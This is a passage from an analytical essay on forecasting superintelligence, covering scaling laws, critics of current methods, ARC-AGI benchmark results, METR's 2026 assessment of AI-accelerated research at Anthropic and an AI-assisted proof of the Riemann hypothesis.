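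A good record on ordinary questions does little to show who is right. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event that does not occur gets a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001. If the true chance was 0.01 per cent, she overstated it a hundredfold, but the score hardly shows it. It would take thousands of such questions to detect the error reliably, and human extinction can happen only once.

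Officials cannot avoid the decision by refusing to name a probability, because doing nothing also has consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and recommend policies that make sense whatever the probability turns out to be. If *B* is the benefit that a measure would bring even if superintelligence never arrived, the condition becomes

*p* × *r* × *L* + *B* > *C*.

When *B* alone is greater than *C*, people can agree on the measure without agreeing about *p*. For example, a hospital benefits from protecting its computers whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI system.

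In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly. They also expect it to remain a tool that people can control. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, and to fund research that reduces uncertainty about AI. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a single failure could then do more damage.

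Their expectation that change will take decades is itself a forecast, so some of their own doubts about forecasts apply to it. Their policy also can't settle the argument over measures that would do a lot of harm if the danger were not real. A long worldwide halt to training more capable systems would delay new medicines along with everything else, so *B* would probably be well below *C*. Anyone who supports or opposes such a halt has to make some judgement about *p*.

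### Now or later

Even if the danger justifies preparation, the work may not need to start now. People could wait until superintelligence is visibly close, when they would know more about it and would not risk wasting money. Yampolskiy replies that safety work may take longer than building superintelligence, so any extra years before it arrives would be welcome as time for that work, not a reason to delay it.

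It helps to add waiting to the earlier example. Suppose that *p* is 5 per cent and that a warning will come if, and only if, the danger is real. Starting now gives an average gain of 4*C*. People who wait pay only if the warning comes, which costs them 0.05*C* on average. If they then have time to finish the remedy, their average gain is 4.95*C*, so waiting is better. If they do not have time, they gain nothing and lose 0.05*C*. Let *f* be the chance that the warning leaves enough time. Waiting is better only if

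5*f* − 0.05 > 4,

which means that *f* must be above 81 per cent. A remedy that takes thirty years would fail this test if the warning came ten years ahead. Yudkowsky's claim that no warning will persuade everyone makes waiting look worse still.

With *p* at 0.5 per cent, however, starting now loses half of *C* on average, while waiting comes out ahead if there is even a 2 per cent chance that the warning leaves enough time. Ng's attitude is therefore reasonable for someone who thinks the danger very unlikely. It is also reasonable for someone who thinks early work would be useless, since the example assumes that researchers can make as much progress now as later. Russell disagreed with Ng about whether early work would be useful. In Scientific American in 2016 he had already proposed designing machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. Such a machine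 would have a reason to let people switch it off, since they might know something about their wishes that it did not.

In July 2025 Brookings called superintelligence remote and said that "there is still plenty of time" to solve the problem of giving it safe values. Its evidence was that AI agents were nowhere near matching even an ordinary human technician at AI research. It did not estimate how long a solution would take. Brookings also discussed *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which AI agents become very good at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, improve themselves ever faster and soon far surpass people. If that forecast is even roughly right, a solution that takes several decades would come too late.

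## Are new ideas still needed? Scaling and its critics, 2017–2026

The time available for such a solution depends partly on what human-level AI still requires. McCarthy, like most of his colleagues, believed it needed new fundamental ideas. From about 2020, some researchers at the leading AI companies argued that scaling and routine engineering improvements would be enough. If they are right, the story of Rutherford and Szilard doesn't apply, because nothing essential remains to be discovered. The arrival date of human-level AI would then depend mainly on money, chips and electricity, which are easier to forecast than ideas.

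### The transformer and the scaling laws

In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose details from the beginning. A transformer compares each word directly with the words before it.

Take the sentence "The lorry could not pass under the bridge because it was too tall." For the word "it", the network calculates a score for each earlier word and turns the scores into shares that add up to one. It then mixes in information from each word according to its share. Suppose that only three words mattered, with scores of 2 for "lorry", 1 for "bridge" and 0 for "pass". The share for "lorry" would be

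e² ÷ (e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 67 per cent,

which leaves 24 per cent for "bridge" and 9 per cent for "pass". During training the network can make these comparisons for every word in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips and made very large networks practical. The drawback is that a passage twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much transformers gain from being larger. They found that the average error in predicting the next word follows a power law. When neither data nor the size of the network holds training back, the error *L* is

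*L* = (*C*₀ ÷ *C*)^0.05,

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *C*₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. An average error of 3.0 means that the model typically gives the right word a probability of 5 per cent. With ten times the computing power the error falls to 2.67, and the probability rises to 7 per cent. Halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing power.

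Those returns are poor but predictable, and the inputs have grown very quickly. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending and 3 for the efficiency of the methods. This gives about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes six years.

A law about prediction error does not show what a model will be able to do. Suppose a test requires a ten-digit number and gives no credit for a partly correct answer. A model that gets each digit right half the time passes about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 per cent per digit, it passes 35 per cent of the time. Someone who looked only at the test results would think a new ability had appeared suddenly, even though the underlying skill had improved steadily. Some of the sudden jumps reported in larger models may be of this kind, and those would not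 be evidence of a breakthrough.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a detective story to explain why predicting words could lead to intelligence. If the story stops just before the detective names the murderer, a model has to work out who did it to predict the next word well. Genewein and colleagues make a theoretical argument based on AIXI, an ideal agent described by mathematicians that does best on average across every task a computer could pose. Most of what AIXI does is prediction. No computer can run it, but training a network on enormous amounts of text may roughly approximate its predicting part. The researchers take this as a reason to think that present methods could achieve a great deal, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

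### Learning from answers that a program can check

Scaling also needs data, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that companies will run out of high-quality text later this decade. One way round the shortage is to train a model on its own attempts at problems. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first widely used "reasoning model", which writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for training such models in January 2025:

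1. The model makes many attempts at the same problem.
2. A program checks each final answer.
3. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, and those in the others less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the rest. If four attempts out of sixteen are right, the average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then counts (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.7 in favour of the steps that led to it, and each wrong one counts about 0.6 against. If all sixteen attempts are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem, so trainers need problems that the model solves only some of the time. DeepSeek reported that training this way raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent, without showing it solutions written by people.

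The method works best where checking is quick and certain. In The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, stresses that programming and mathematics give fast, clear feedback, while a cancer treatment may take years to show whether it works. He argues that people use AI first where feedback is best, so each later gain will be harder to get. He is probably right about medicine, but a model may carry over habits it learned in mathematics, such as checking its own work, to problems that can't be marked automatically.

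### What the sceptics say is missing

In March 2025 the AAAI, the society that had polled its fellows for Etzioni, published a survey alongside a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 participants, 67 per cent of them from academia.

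The 76 per cent may not be a share of all 475 participants, because AAAI (2025) let them choose which themes to answer questions on. Only 31 per cent, or about 147 people, answered those on AI systems with bodies, for example. Those who chose the theme of AGI may have held stronger views than those who skipped it. The question was also narrow, so a researcher who expected scaling plus one clever change to how models remember to produce human-level AI within five years should have given the same answer as one who thought the whole field's approach was wrong.

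The panel said that the systems of the time planned poorly over long periods, could not keep learning, lacked a structured memory for particular events, and had trouble with cause and effect and with the physical world. Some of these complaints are old. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects arguments published up to 2019, and its list of problems unsolved for decades includes answering open-ended questions and handling objects with a robot arm. Chatbots now routinely answer open-ended questions, but handling objects with a robot arm is still difficult.

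Individual critics have made more specific claims, which events could refute:

| Critic | What current methods lack | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | An internal model of the world that predicts what actions will do | A language model that plans well in surroundings it has never met |
| Gary Marcus | Reliability, which he thinks requires explicit symbols and rules | A larger network that people can safely leave unsupervised in unfamiliar cases |
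| François Chollet | The ability to learn new skills from little experience | A language model that masters new tasks with as little practice as a person |
| Ilya Sutskever | The human ability to apply what one has learned to new cases | A model that gains this ability from scaling alone |
| Demis Hassabis | Perhaps one or two more advances as large as the transformer | Human-level AI without any such advance |

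In early 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that larger language models alone would never reach human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2025). A small child knows that dropped cups fall, long before she can describe it, and people rarely write such things down because everyone knows them. LeCun therefore wants to train networks largely on video, so that they learn to predict in outline what will happen next.

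Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent decades criticizing neural networks for their errors. Errors matter more as tasks get longer. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Newer models make fewer mistakes and catch more of them, but errors are still a problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that the model's rate of hallucination (stating falsehoods as facts) on one test of knowledge was 51 per cent, down from 92 per cent for its predecessor, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The improvement is large, but Marcus could fairly say that such a system still needs supervision.

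Sutskever said in November 2025 that the years since 2020 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said around the same time that human-level AI might need one or two more big breakthroughs. Neither thinks human-level AI is very far off.

### Puzzles and games that nobody has seen before

Chollet's claim has had the clearest test, because he designed one for it. According to ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, he defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. That year he also published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as every shape dropping to the bottom. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different in each puzzle, and apply it to a new grid.

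ARC Prize launched a competition in 2024 partly to oppose the belief that "scale is all you need". Around then its co-founder, François Chollet, called large language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. He had good evidence from the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in early 2025 without reasoning training, solved only about 10 per cent. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had already solved more than 75 per cent in December 2024. ARC Prize (2025) describes late 2024 as when AI moved beyond pure memorization.

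In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, with harder rules. At least two people had solved each puzzle, and a typical participant could solve more than half, but the best AI systems solved only a few per cent. NVARC, the team that won that year's competition, scored 24.03 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how the team relied heavily on artificial practice puzzles and also trained its model further on the examples in each new puzzle before answering. By early 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 per cent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 four teams in the competition passed 85 per cent, and the best scored 91.25. Their programs can run offline, so they did not depend on a company's largest model.

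ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess the aim and plan how to achieve it. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that people can solve every game. The best AI systems at the time scored under 1 per cent. Within six months, Astra had raised the top score under the foundation's standard conditions to 62.7 per cent.

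Astra's score depended heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers and which tools it can use. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" harness uses memory features designed by the model's own developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both:

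| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

OpenAI had explained the problem in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

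TNW objects that many people, including its own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison between the models uses that harness for both, and the jump is still large, from 7.8 to 62.7. The adapter is better for comparisons with human players, who also remember their recent thoughts. It matters to the dispute over breakthroughs because it added so little to the model. Much of what had looked like an inability to learn was a memory problem that engineers could fix with existing features.

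"Humans can solve 100 per cent" means that people solved every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games. The score depends on both finishing a level and the number of moves taken. The foundation compares each AI system's moves with the median for people who completed the level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that median on 96 per cent of levels.

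That is strong evidence against Chollet's claim in its general form. His foundation had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from machines, and it now accepts that Astra has passed human parity on this measure. The result also counts against a broad version of LeCun's claim. Astra wrote compact, almost algebraic notes on where objects were and what each control did, and used them to plan several moves ahead. It had built a working model of a new, though very simple, world. Chollet could reply that a model trained to reason, which keeps notes and revises them, is no longer the kind of system he called a dead end.

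### What the critics can still answer

A high score may come from practice at one kind of test. In *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), researchers at the technology company Cognizant trained a tiny transformer, with 75 million weights, only on ARC puzzles. After a little over four hours of training on a single chip, it could solve about 76 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It is not generally intelligent, since it cannot read a sentence. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored only about 17 per cent.

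Astra is not a specialist like that, but its gains were uneven. On the version of its index in use at the launch, Artificial Analysis gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced and found it worse at some tasks, including scientific programming and banking support. If a new general ability had produced the jump on ARC-AGI-3, we would expect more improvement on other tests. OpenAI could have trained Astra on many similar games without seeing the hidden ones, but the published results do not show whether it did.

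The comparison with people also counts moves only from the beginning of a game. It leaves out the text and practice that went into training, which is far more than anyone could get through in a lifetime. Defenders of Astra can answer that human players also start with an advantage, inherited from evolution. Both points are right, and how quickly a machine learns once it has been switched on matters most to someone who wants to know whether it could take over a person's work.

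Physical skill is a separate gap. ARC Prize points out that its games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The games also have no objects that slip, bend or wear out. In the AAAI report, the chapter on embodied AI argues that a system which only reads or watches videos cannot learn how to act, because it never finds out what its own actions would do. But the chapter also says that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about cause and effect, and that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to robots that match or exceed people. A machine could do all the intellectual work of a structural engineer without being able to lay a brick. Poor physical skill therefore counts against human-level AI only if it makes a system worse at thinking.

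Continual learning is probably the critics' best remaining example. After training, a model's weights don't change in ordinary use. A new clerk at an insurance office learns within a year which customers pay late and which forms always come back with mistakes. A model can keep notes on such things and consult them later. That may be enough for facts, but skills may require more, since reading even excellent notes on riding a bicycle doesn't teach a person to ride one. Updating the weights every day is risky because new lessons can overwrite old ones. Psychologists described this "catastrophic interference" in neural networks in 1989, and researchers have since reduced it but not eliminated it.

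### Four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues distinguish two stages that arguments about scaling often conflate. The first is closing the gap between today's systems and human-level AI. They report a relatively broad consensus that current methods will not be enough to close it, and list continual learning, much longer memory and robust decision-making among the things that are missing. But they class these as "evolutions" of current methods, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like a completely new kind of network or training procedure.

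The other stage leads from human-level AI to superintelligence, and their four routes concern only this stage.

| Route | How it would work | Does it need a breakthrough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More computing power, larger models, and more and faster copies | Perhaps not, if chips, energy and data keep growing |
| Paradigm shifts | New kinds of network, training or hardware | Yes, by definition |
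| Coordinated agents | Many AI systems divide up work, as a company does | Unclear |
| Recursive self-improvement | AI systems improve the code, data and organisation of later ones | Perhaps, but AI systems might make it themselves |

Genewein and colleagues would call a system superintelligent if it outperformed tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Ten thousand copies of a human-level system, each running ten times as fast as a person, would put in as many hours in one year as ten thousand experts do in ten. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of fast copies would not amount to superintelligence. Scaling therefore looks like the most straightforward route, but hours of work are a poor measure of insight if the problem needs an idea that no single copy can have. The supply of chips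 might not keep up either. Mukunda cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors that the number of researchers needed to double chip density has grown more than eighteenfold since the early 1970s.

A group of AI systems can share information much faster than a human organisation, and one AI manager could in principle talk to every member of staff. But human groups benefit from members who know different things. Ten thousand copies of one model may all miss the same error. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question whether such a group can do much more than a single copy.

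With recursive self-improvement, everything depends on whether each step is easier or harder than the last. Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then

1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

and ability would become infinite at the end of the second year, which cannot happen in the real world. If every doubling takes a year, growth is fast but never runs away, and if each takes twice as long as the last, ten doublings need 1,023 years. Genewein and colleagues expect real limits to stop the first pattern long before infinity, but they do not know when. One limit is evaluation. If an AI system proposes a thousand changes to its successor, somebody or something has to find out which of them are improvements, and large experiments take time however quickly the system thinks.

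Only one of the four routes requires a breakthrough by definition. Anyone who says that superintelligence is remote because breakthroughs are unpredictable therefore has to show that the other three routes will fail or that researchers will not reach human-level AI.

### Were the past advances breakthroughs?

The transformer is a borderline case if a breakthrough has to do what more effort and computing power could not. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best older networks did almost as well as transformers on the first words of a passage, but stopped improving further in, while transformers continued to gain. This suggests the older design had a limit. But researchers have since built other networks that read a passage in order and perform nearly as well as transformers of similar size. Without the transformer, researchers might have reached similar performance a few years later with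 a different design.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning models belong to the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues count extra computation at the time of answering as part of it. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) adopts their four routes but puts search at the time of answering under paradigm shifts. The ingredients of reasoning models were familiar, since reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, was decades old by 2024. But the results on ARC-AGI-1 suggest that no company could have afforded to match these models by training a larger model on more text.

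If these advances were engineering, the field has gone from rough translation to winning unfamiliar games without a breakthrough, and the remaining gaps may close in the same way. If they were breakthroughs, the critics were right that scaling alone was not enough, but the missing ideas arrived quickly. Two breakthroughs in the nine years from 2017 to 2026 is an average of one every 4.5 years. If human-level AI needs two more in sequence, and they arrive at the same rate, the chance of having both within ten years is about 65 per cent.

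That figure deserves little trust. It is based on two advances chosen because they succeeded, and on the assumption that the next two will be no harder. A 2017 list of the discoveries AI needed might well have left out a better way to compare the words in a sentence, but it would certainly have included continual learning, which researchers had already sought for almost thirty years and still have not fully achieved.

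## AI systems as contributors to the missing research, 2025–2026

By 2026, many researchers trying to make AI systems learn continually and plan better were using AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next. Russell warned against betting that human ingenuity would fail. The case for his warning is now stronger, because AI systems can supply some of the ingenuity.

AI contributions to research matter for forecasts because the number of human researchers grows slowly. It takes years to train a scientist, but a company can run another thousand copies of an AI system as soon as it has the chips. The average wait for a breakthrough may therefore shrink over time. In the earlier example of three breakthroughs, halving the average wait made success within twenty years four times as likely.

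AI systems that do research also weaken the objection that superintelligence may need an idea no human could think of. An AI system could come up with the idea, and people would only have to recognise that it works.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems and their risks. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026), an article on a small blog, the work took about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR's staff saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models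 for free.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. A single test is little use over several years, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. The index instead estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, much as an examiner might compare pupils who sat different papers. In Epoch's version, a model's expected score on a test is

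1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks.

METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to about two years of progress in one. Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says METR's figure was higher because it included models the company had not yet released.

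Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, sees the timing as another clue, because the pace picked up around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours on its own. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but would not easily explain why it lasted. But METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025.

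The 1.9 figure depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's alternative methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. One explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4 is that Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, so its own improvement exaggerates the whole field's progress. Another is that Anthropic's models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

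The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at 1.4, using different reasoning. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and he argued that such a run brings a jump in ability that does not recur every year. Suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19. If 5 of those 19 points were a one-time gain from the larger run, the underlying pace is 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were the part Anthropic had allowed it to publish.

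Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR said that even its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine the removed evidence.

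Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR. It had no financial stake in the answer, and in May METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on automated research as too weak to support the company's conclusion. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had not expected to find much acceleration. METR's view deserves some weight because it changed after the team saw the data. But outsiders can check only the public scores, which fit a pace of 1.4 almost as well as a pace of 2.

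### Why a twelvefold gain can become a twofold one

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger figure for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of its best internal model said, on average, that they were about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. The answers came from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treated them as very weak evidence. In a separate survey of 349 technical workers, summarized in METR's *Featured Research*, the median answer was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR doubted even that estimate.

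Staff could be right about the twelvefold gain, however, and the company still only twice as fast. Let *s* be the share of research time that AI affects and *k* the factor by which it speeds up that share. The whole process then runs

1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times as fast. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the result is about 2. Making the same 55 per cent infinitely fast would raise it only to 2.2, because people would still spend as long as before on everything else. To go much faster, a company has to hand over more kinds of work.

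Anthropic staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and less through work it did entirely by itself. McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. METR did see signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. One researcher described finding promising directions because people could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If each idea has a 5 per cent chance of working, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten will work. A person still has to choose the problem and recognize which ideas worked.

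Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 5 November McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy. Five days later, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this claim on the models it expected to build, not on those it already had. In a document from the day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the document assessed a single model, while the filing concerned the direction of the company's research.

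On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to in the near future. He said the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and suggests that such warnings are good for business. That is a reason to discount Anthropic's statements, but less of a reason to discount METR's.

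### The Riemann hypothesis

The other major evidence of that month came from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about the zeta function, which for numbers *s* greater than 1 is the sum

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime number, so the function carries information about how the primes are distributed. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. He conjectured that, apart from some easily explained exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of one half.

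If Riemann was right, the primes are about as evenly spread as they can be. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that for any number *x* above a few thousand, the error in this formula is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π, which for a million is about 550. By 2020 computers had confirmed that about the first twelve trillion zeros were where Riemann said they should be, but a proof has to cover infinitely many.

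On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The work took about six weeks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that he directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He credits Claude, for example, with a choice in the use of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetrical function into another of a different kind. The argument links many such lifts in a chain, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* reports that Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge says he has a limited command of some of the mathematics. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," he wrote in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

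He published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of an argument. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so people can know the steps are valid without trusting Claude or reading the proof. They still have to check that the file proves Riemann's exact statement and assumes nothing unproved.

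The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the statement and the proof and certified the next day that both were correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.) Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the theorem was the version of the hypothesis already in Mathlib and that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Independent checking programs also accepted the proof, one in 3 minutes 15 seconds and another in under 28 minutes, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*. Two of the programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false argument.

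Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original to a wider family of functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the verified proof covers the version for Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15 and so on, but not all the broader conjectures with the same name.

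The Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said that no human understood it, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. The mathematician whose name the proof bears says he does not fully understand parts of it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the checks, has released a draft explaining the methods. Until such work is complete, it will be hard to say whether Claude supplied a new idea or found a very long route through known ones. In the four-colour proof of 1976, by contrast, people had the idea and the computer worked through the cases.

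The announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Alpöge called the timing "horrible". The company's interest in the result matters less because anyone with a large enough computer can run the checks. Alpöge's account of who thought of what can't be checked this way, because it rests on his own note. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that the note did not specify which version of Claude he had used.

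OpenAI had said in September that an unreleased version of its tools had helped to solve part of another famous problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop infinite speeds. ENTER.CO, which still described this as the company's claim in late November, gives a reported cost of $15 million and says that 10,000 AI systems worked in parallel. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes for both problems, considers a solution only when it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it, so neither result can win the prize before the second half of 2028.

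The Riemann proof came much sooner than many specialists had thought likely. A quarter of the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had given AI only about a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Whether AI solved this one depends on how much credit Alpöge deserves, but the proof makes it hard to argue that AI systems can contribute only routine work to a discovery.

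### Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research

Claude could try many arguments for the Riemann hypothesis because a program could easily reject the bad ones. Some problems in AI research also have results that are easy to check. In the NanoGPT speedrun, for instance, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time, so entries can be compared by timing them.

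Most of the missing discoveries are harder to check. Suppose a laboratory has enough computing power to test 100 new training methods a month, and one proposal in 200 is good. It will find a good one every two months on average. An AI system that produces 10,000 proposals of the same quality doesn't help, because the laboratory can still test only 100. If the system instead raises the share of good proposals to one in 50, the laboratory will find two good methods a month on average. The useful skill is judging which ideas deserve a test, and it is harder to train because testing each idea is slow and expensive. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one.

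In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering but failed at the part of the research that no program could grade. The papers' original authors judged the two results and rejected both. The study covered only two cases, and Anthropic had released stronger models by November.

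Ordinary programming shows a milder version of the same gap. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, the maintainers of several software projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI agents' changes that had passed the automatic tests. A laboratory that counted passed tests would have thought its agents about twice as useful as they were.

For years, Yann LeCun has used driving to support his claim that current systems lack a model of the physical world. A teenager learns to drive in about twenty hours of practice, while companies have needed vastly more data to build self-driving cars, and nobody sells a robot that can do the housework. His examples are good evidence against calling these systems generally intelligent, but weaker evidence about whether AI can speed up AI research, since a machine-learning researcher works almost entirely at a computer. If AI systems found the missing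 ideas, those might include the ones robots need.

Scores on mathematics tests make it harder to draw a simple lesson from the Riemann proof. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that these scores had not risen much faster than before, even as AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Test scores can therefore fail to reflect an important gain as well as exaggerate one, and METR lists both possibilities among the limits of its own estimate.

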